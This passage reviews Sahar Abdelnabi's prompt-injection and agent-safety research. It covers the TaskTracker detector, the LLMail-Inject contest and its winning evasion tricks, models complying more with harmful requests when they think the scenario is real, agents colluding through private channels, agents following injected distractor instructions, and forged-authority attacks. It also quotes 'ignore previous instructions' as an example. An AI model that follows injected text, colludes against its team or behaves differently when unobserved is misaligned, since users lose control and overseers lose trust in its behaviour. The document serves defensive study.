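In her research statement, Abdelnabi writes that TaskTracker generalises significantly better than classifiers trained on explicit attacks. The comparison with Prompt Guard clearly supports this. Prompt Shields, which had the advantage of training on similar examples, did better on the internal set until the team retrained TaskTracker.

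A detector like this could succeed for the wrong reason, for instance by responding only to a sudden change of topic. To test this, the team injected a second question about the same paragraph, and the classifier still reached 0.999 in its best layers. They also tried clean texts in which the question occurs naturally, for example after "you may be wondering" and followed by its answer. The classifier could barely distinguish these from injections in early layers (0.58 to 0.62) but could in later ones (0.989 to 0.997), so it evidently responds to more than the presence of a question.

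It's less clear whether the detector responds to instructions the model will follow. One test used a second version of the detector, which is trained on triplets, as *VisualPhishNet* was, and measures how far the activations have moved from the user's task. The team asked a model to summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations, which are full of requests. The average distance was 1.15 with a mild warning that the text was only a conversation, and 0.54, about the same as for clean text, with a strong warning to ignore any requests in it. This suggests that the signal depends on how the model treats the requests. But in another test, distances were similar whether or not the model had carried out the injected task. The detector probably registers that the model has processed text as an instruction, without predicting whether the model will follow it.

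The method needs access to a model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary interface can use it only by running a second, open model as a stand-in. Long injections produced a weaker signal in some tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

The team tried to evade their own detector twice, once by disguising the injected text as a step in the user's task and once by telling the model to lie about its new instructions. Both attempts failed, and the team suspected that evasion would not be straightforward. Two failed attempts by a detector's own developers are weak evidence, however, and the team was already preparing a much harder test.

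### LLMail-Inject

Abdelnabi helped organise a contest at SaTML 2024 in which teams tried to protect a secret in an LLM's prompt and extract other teams' secrets. For SaTML 2025 she co-led LLMail-Inject with Fay, Cherubin and Benjamin Pannell of Microsoft, working with organisers from ISTA and ETH Zurich.

The contest simulated an email assistant that could read a user's inbox and send messages. According to MSRC's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), each contestant played an attacker who sent the user one email. The user then asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what the latest emails about a project contained. To win a level, the attacker's email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant perform a specific action the user had not requested. In some scenarios the assistant retrieved the email automatically, while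 in others the attacker had to write it so a search would find it. Some levels also required the attacker to obtain information from the inbox.

Contestants knew which defence they faced, so they could adapt to it. This makes the contest a better test than a fixed collection of old attacks, which a defence may block simply because nobody wrote them with that defence in mind. There were five defences:

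- Prompt Shields, the classifier that reads the text.
- TaskTracker.
- An LLM acting as a judge of whether the text contains an attack.
- Spotlighting, which marks the outside text, for instance by putting a symbol between its words, and tells the model not to obey anything marked.
- All four together.

Each defence protected two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources. Combining the defences and models with four scenarios made 40 levels.

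The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with $10,000 in prizes. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 participants in 224 teams and 370,724 submissions, or about 1,650 per team. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports 292 teams, probably because it includes the second round. Several prize-winners co-wrote the paper.

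The winner, who competed alone, solved 36 of the 40 levels, as did the runners-up from the security company Trend Micro. Each defence guarded eight levels, so both must have beaten every defence in at least half of its levels, including Abdelnabi's own detector and the combination of all four individual defences. The two evasion attempts in the TaskTracker paper had therefore given little indication of what a determined attacker could do.

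Some attacks worked against one defence but not another. One prize-winner found that attacks worked better when they imitated the formatting marks that structure a chat, but that the LLM judge tended to detect the imitation. He got around the judge by using web-page code, which has many of the same symbols. Other teams worked on how the two models distribute their attention. The winner preferred to build up short prompts and test them step by step.

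The number of solved levels doesn't show how much each defence helped. A defence that is broken after 1,000 attempts is more useful than one that is broken after three, especially if the company can notice the attempts and block the sender. On the other hand, contestants couldn't read the assistant's replies, while the winner pointed out that a real attacker could, by testing the attack on their own account first.

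MSRC opened a second round in March 2025 with improved defences, including a version of TaskTracker that used newer models and a blocklist built from the successful attacks to catch both them and their paraphrases. The organisers also published the contest's attacks so that others could train and test defences on them.

### Did Microsoft deploy the detector?

In her research statement, from about the end of 2024, Abdelnabi says she was leading efforts to get TaskTracker tested and "potentially deployed" at Microsoft. It was still a research project in July 2025, when Microsoft published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The article lists Prompt Shields as the detection tool in use and places TaskTracker under foundational research, which it describes as a basis for the next generation of defences. It does not indicate that TaskTracker was protecting a product.

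In the same article, Microsoft explains that no detector is enough because reliably detecting indirect prompt injection is an open research problem. It therefore designs its products so that a successful injection does little harm. For example, after an outside researcher showed that an assistant could leak data through links to images, Microsoft blocked that route altogether. It also requires users to approve some actions, such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted.

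Abdelnabi therefore counts even harmless injected instructions as a flaw, whereas Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. Abdelnabi's definition suits a detector, which has to react before anyone knows the consequences, while Microsoft's is more practical for a company deciding which reports to fix first.

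Later tests on other defences support Microsoft's caution. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including Abdelnabi's thesis examiner Florian Tramèr, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of them with success rates above 90%, although many of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Guard were among the 12, while TaskTracker was not. Going into 2026, the case for relying on a detector alone was weak. A filter can make attacks harder, but limiting what the assistant can do gives stronger protection.

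### Reasoning about being tested

Abdelnabi also used activations to study a problem with safety tests. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the results may not apply to ordinary use. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) examined three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They use "test awareness" to mean only that this reasoning mentions a test or a made-up scenario.

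They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. In each pair, one version named a plausible website or organisation and the other named an obviously fictitious one. A separate LLM marked the passages in which the reasoning mentioned a test. A linear classifier trained on the activations distinguished these passages from ordinary reasoning with 93% to 95% accuracy.

TaskTracker only reads activations, but here the researchers also changed the model. They found the 800 rows of its weights that were most closely aligned with the classifier's "aware" direction *m*, and shifted each row *w*:

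$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, m$$

A positive α produced more reasoning about tests and a negative one produced less. In QwQ-32B, for example, such reasoning appeared in 22.9% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests before the edits. Editing could reduce this to zero or raise it to 54.7%.

To test whether behaviour also changed, they gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university and from an invented one. The table shows how often the models complied, first for real institutions and then for invented ones.

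| Model | Unmodified | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% / 69.7% | 28.8% / 53.0% | 56.3% / 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% / 37.5% | 41.8% / 68.0% | 22.2% / 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% / 20.8% | 9.4% / 15.4% | 27.5% / 40.2% |

Without any editing, all three models complied much more often when the institution was fictional. A safety test that uses names like "Test University" could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice.

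Qwen3 is the more worrying case because it complied about twice as often after the edit suppressed its reasoning about tests. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that this reasoning had been limiting harmful actions, so an ordinary safety test could miss the model's worst behaviour. The edit may instead have damaged Qwen3's refusals in general. The edits that reduced test awareness could be up to five times as strong as those that increased it, and Qwen3 complied slightly more often even when the edit increased its test awareness. But the other two models became more cautious when their test awareness fell, which is hard to explain by general damage. The experiment also covers only one simple kind of task. On the two broader sets of requests, the researchers saw no significant change in how often the models complied.

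Abdelnabi continued to work with Fritz's group during these years. She co-wrote *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at the language-processing conference ACL. The paper showed that LLMs asked to pick a typical value tend to shift from the statistical average towards an ideal.

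## Tübingen since October 2025: the COMPASS group and the safety of interacting agents

On 1 October 2025, Abdelnabi started her own research group in Tübingen, Germany. She is a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European machine-learning research network. According to the institute's announcement, she is also an independent research group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and is affiliated with the Tübingen AI Center, which the Max Planck Institute runs with the University of Tübingen.

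Her group is called COMPASS, for "COoperative Machine intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems". The group's page lists two doctoral students, Katharina Deckenbach and Johannes Taraz, and two interns, Abhinav Kumar and Luca Scionis. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports the group's work on sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. According to the institute's notice *PI Sahar Abdelnabi Awarded Funding from Coefficient Giving*, the money is for benchmarks that take context into account and for training methods.

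### The agenda she brought with her

In the research statement she wrote at Microsoft, Abdelnabi argues that developers should consider safety "at least equally important" as capabilities. She presents this as necessary for getting the benefits of AI. She also wants to use LLMs herself, for example to suggest scientific hypotheses that people then check.

Abdelnabi thought the usual defences against indirect prompt injection would not suit future agents, because they try to stop a model from acting on anything in outside data, while an agent has to talk to other agents and change its plans when it learns something new. She proposed asking instead whether sharing a piece of information or taking an action is appropriate in its context. The idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which a flow of information is acceptable if it follows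 the norms of its setting. For instance, a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an employer.

She also worried about agents that remember their users. Such an agent could reinforce a user's bad preferences or become better at manipulating the user. An attacker could also train a model to misbehave only after it has collected certain information, which testers would find very hard to detect before release. In May 2026 she co-wrote *Hidden in Memory*, a related paper on poisoned agent memories.

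Abdelnabi writes that human oversight "may not be sustainable" for advanced agents and suggests requiring another advanced agent as a mediator. Somebody would then have to oversee the mediator. She still wants people involved, and in the same statement she calls for agents that hand control back to humans when appropriate.

Abdelnabi gives a fuller argument for attacking interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. If developers rely on activations to detect lying, an attacker may find a way to make a model lie while its activations look truthful. She thinks people who build such methods should try seriously to break them. LLMail-Inject was her first attempt to organise such attacks, and the contestants beat her own detector.

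Abdelnabi wrote *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) with Chris Hicks, Konrad Rieck and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi after a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl. It similarly calls for treating agent benchmarks with the same suspicion as any other security product. In May 2026, Deckenbach led a related paper, *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, which continues Abdelnabi's earlier work on test awareness.

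### Six parties and 720 possible deals

Abdelnabi's research on interacting agents began before she moved to Tübingen. With Amr Gomaa of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and three colleagues at CISPA, she turned a classroom negotiation exercise into a test for LLMs. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) describes the games, in which six parties negotiate over a building project. One party leads the project, another funds it, and others, such as environmentalists, want to restrict or stop it.

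The parties have to settle five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, adding up to at most 100 points, and a minimum it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties, including the leader and the funder, reach their minimum. About 55 deals in the basic game succeed.

The agents take 24 turns. On each turn, one agent reads the latest messages, makes private calculations and posts a public proposal. The leader then makes the final offer. The team presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Its results are now out of date because the models are from 2023 and 2024.

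| Group of agents | Games ending in a successful deal |
|---|---|
| All GPT-4 | 81% |
| All GPT-3.5 | 20% |
| GPT-4, but with GPT-3.5 as leader | 50% |
| GPT-4, with one greedy party that wants to restrict the project | 57% |
| GPT-4, with a greedy leader | 27% |
| GPT-4, with a saboteur who picks a victim | 63% |
| GPT-4, with a saboteur who has an assigned victim | 58% |

Weaker agents could also end up with worse terms. Abdelnabi later warned that this could be unfair to people with cheaper assistants, who might get worse deals. She also noted that a group that protects itself by trusting the majority may silence legitimate minorities along with saboteurs.

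But it is unclear whether the games measure negotiation. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) had the leader play alone, with the rules but no messages from the other parties. With GPT-4o mini, the lone leader found a successful deal in 80% or 90% of games, depending on how long it could think, compared with 80% when all six agents negotiated. The leader can infer much of what the other parties want from the public description. For example, an environmental league will obviously object to permanent ecological damage. The other parties also don't cast their own votes, because the software accepts a deal for them whenever it meets their minimum.

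This is a convincing objection to the basic game as a test of negotiation, even with only ten games per setting. It is less convincing for the hostile variants. García and colleagues did not run the sabotage games without communication, and one greedy opponent should not have lowered the success rate from 81% to 57% if the leader ignored all messages. With 20 games per setting, though, that difference is only about five games.

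### Firewalls between assistants

GPT-3.5 revealed its secret scores in a quarter of its messages, although its instructions forbade this. The same failure would be a serious privacy problem in a personal assistant with access to medical and bank records. Abdelnabi studied this problem with Gomaa, Eugene Bagdasarian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and two others, in work she began at Microsoft. In their scenario, a user's assistant talks to a company's agent to plan a trip, look for a home or buy insurance, and the company's agent may try to extract private data or manipulate the assistant.

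In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) put a filter on each side of the assistant. In the first, an LLM converts each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as price per night and star rating, and an ordinary program deletes anything that does not fit. The form has no field for urgency, flattery or new instructions. Because names can contain any text, the program replaces them with codes. If an attacker calls a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the assistant receives only "hotel_3".

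The second filter reduces the detail in the user's data before the assistant receives it. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". This filter never receives the company agent's messages, so the agent cannot manipulate it into releasing more. An LLM writes the rules for both filters from sample conversations.

The team tested the system with 864 attacks. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in the travel scenario.

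| Protection | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Filter on the user's data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Filter on incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Across all three scenarios, the two filters together reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from about 85% to 10% and that of security attacks from 60% to 3%. The plans were usually as good as before or slightly better, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant material to deal with. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, completed somewhat less of its travel tasks.

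Abdelnabi and colleagues call the protection structural because it does not depend on the assistant recognising an attack. This is an advantage over a detector. However, the program checks only the form of an entry, not its truth, so a dishonest hotel can still enter a false star rating. The method also needs a narrow subject with predictable fields. As the team acknowledges, it would not work for a search assistant that has to read whole web pages.

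### Colosseum

The firewalls protect an agent from outsiders, but in a multi-agent system, where several agents work on a shared task, the threat may come from other agents in the group. Some of them may collude, coordinating toward a goal of their own at the expense of the shared task.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure it. Researchers at UMass Amherst led the project, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are among its eight authors. The experiments run on a testbed from *Terrarium* (2025), an earlier paper by many of the same people. Agents in the testbed communicate through shared message boards that researchers can monitor.

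The main measure is regret, the difference between the best result the team could have achieved and the one it did achieve:

$$\text{regret} = F(x^{*}) - F(\tilde{x})$$

Here *F* is the team's score, $x^{*}$ the best possible set of choices and $\tilde{x}$ the actual one. Suppose three agents divide up some tasks and could earn at most 100 points together. If two of them mislead the third into taking an unsuitable task and the team earns 80, the regret is 20.

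Regret alone does not show who benefited, so the researchers also calculate what each agent lost. They subtract what the agent earned from the most it could have earned by changing only its own choices. If the two colluders lost 2 and 4 points and the third agent lost 21, the colluders' average loss is 3 and their "coalition advantage" is 21 − 3 = 18. Separately, an LLM rates the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

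In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a channel that the rest of their team could not read. They tested nineteen models, first with ordinary cooperative instructions and then with instructions to maximise the pair's joint reward.

| Change after adding the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
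| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues call the first column "unprompted collusion" and conclude that most models have a propensity for it. The count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for that. It includes any increase, however small, and if the channel had no effect and each model were about as likely to go up as down, 11 or more would go up about one time in three. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. One of their examples of unprompted collusion sounds like ordinary teamwork, with an agent telling its partner which task it is taking and suggesting that they avoid duplicates.

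The evidence that models collude when told to is much stronger. Even then, they can engage in "collusion on paper", where agents plan in their messages to collude but choose actions that don't carry out the plan. They may coordinate badly, for example, or have no action available that would help them. When Abdelnabi presented the work in April 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Colosseum* (2026) described this as a gap between intent in language and outcomes in behaviour.

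This complicates her idea of an AI mediator, which would need to check agents' actions as well as their messages. If it only read messages, it would flag plans that have no effect and could miss agents that gain an advantage without discussing it.

In a simulated hospital, colluding agents achieved their aims more reliably when their group included the agent that distributed supplies. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against other information each significantly reduced collusion. Both measures are simple, but monitoring works only if the operator knows that the channel exists.

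### Following the right instructions

By 2026, coding agents were working for long periods in a computer's terminal, where they read documentation, error messages and comments by strangers. Some of the instructions in these texts are necessary for the job, and *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape et al., 2026) tests whether agents can tell which. Abdelnabi is the only one of the paper's eight authors from Tübingen, and the other seven are at CISPA.

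They started with 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and removed a necessary detail from each user's request. They put the detail (the "cue") where the agent would probably find it, next to an unrelated instruction (the "distractor"). They dropped six tasks that an agent could still solve without the cue. In one example, the user wants to recover missing database records. The cue identifies the corrupted file, and the distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version in a new file.

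The score multiplies two rates,

$$T = U \times R$$

where *U* is how often an agent solves the task after encountering the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request, and *R* is how often it ignores the distractor. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Used the cue (*U*) | Ignored the distractor (*R*) | Task alignment (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
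| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally capable, so capability does not explain the difference between them. Most agents finished the user's job and also did the unrelated one.

It's debatable how bad this is. The distractors were harmless, and software projects often contain standing rules, such as keeping a log, that a good coding agent should follow unprompted. An agent that follows an instruction to save a version number would not necessarily follow one to leak a password. The results for defences are harder to dismiss. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences against prompt injection, and all of them made agents follow fewer distractors, but mostly by suppressing the cues as well. One that rewrites suspicious text cut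 the share of distractors that GPT-5.4 mini carried out from 65% to 3%, but it also cut the share of tasks the model solved from 36% to 1%.

### Is separating instructions from data enough?

In her research statement, Abdelnabi proposed training models on inputs labelled by trustworthiness, partly to help them separate instructions from data. She now considers this separation useful for simple applications but inadequate for more autonomous agents. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent has to find out whether the approval is real. If it ignores everything in the email, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

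They return to contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by forging a quotation from the user (a false sender) or inventing a company policy (a false permission). An automated attacker that used such lies succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

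In another experiment, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version contained a claim that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other contained a neutral request. Meta's Prompt Guard classifier scored 0.43 at telling the two apart and its successor scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The low scores partly reflect the test, because both versions asked for something, and whether the assistant should comply depended on the user's instructions, which the classifiers did not receive.

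More surprisingly, a model further trained to resist prompt injection sent more unrequested replies than the original. When the user had asked only for a summary, and no replies should have been sent, Llama 3.3 70B replied to about half of the emails. SecAlign, the version with the further training, replied to 85% of the neutral emails and 88% of those that claimed authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught SecAlign to resist typical attack phrases, or assumed a simpler situation in which it should never act on outside text. They compared only one pair of models, so the result does not show that such training generally has this effect.

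They argue informally, from examples like the refund, that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. If a request would be proper given certain facts, an attacker can claim those facts are true, and the agent cannot tell from the message alone whether they are. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to a human clerk and sets no lower limit on how often attacks succeed. It also holds only if the agent cannot check the claims. An agent that can look up the approval in the department's own records, or ask the head of department, can often tell a true claim from a false one, though it then works more slowly and with less autonomy.
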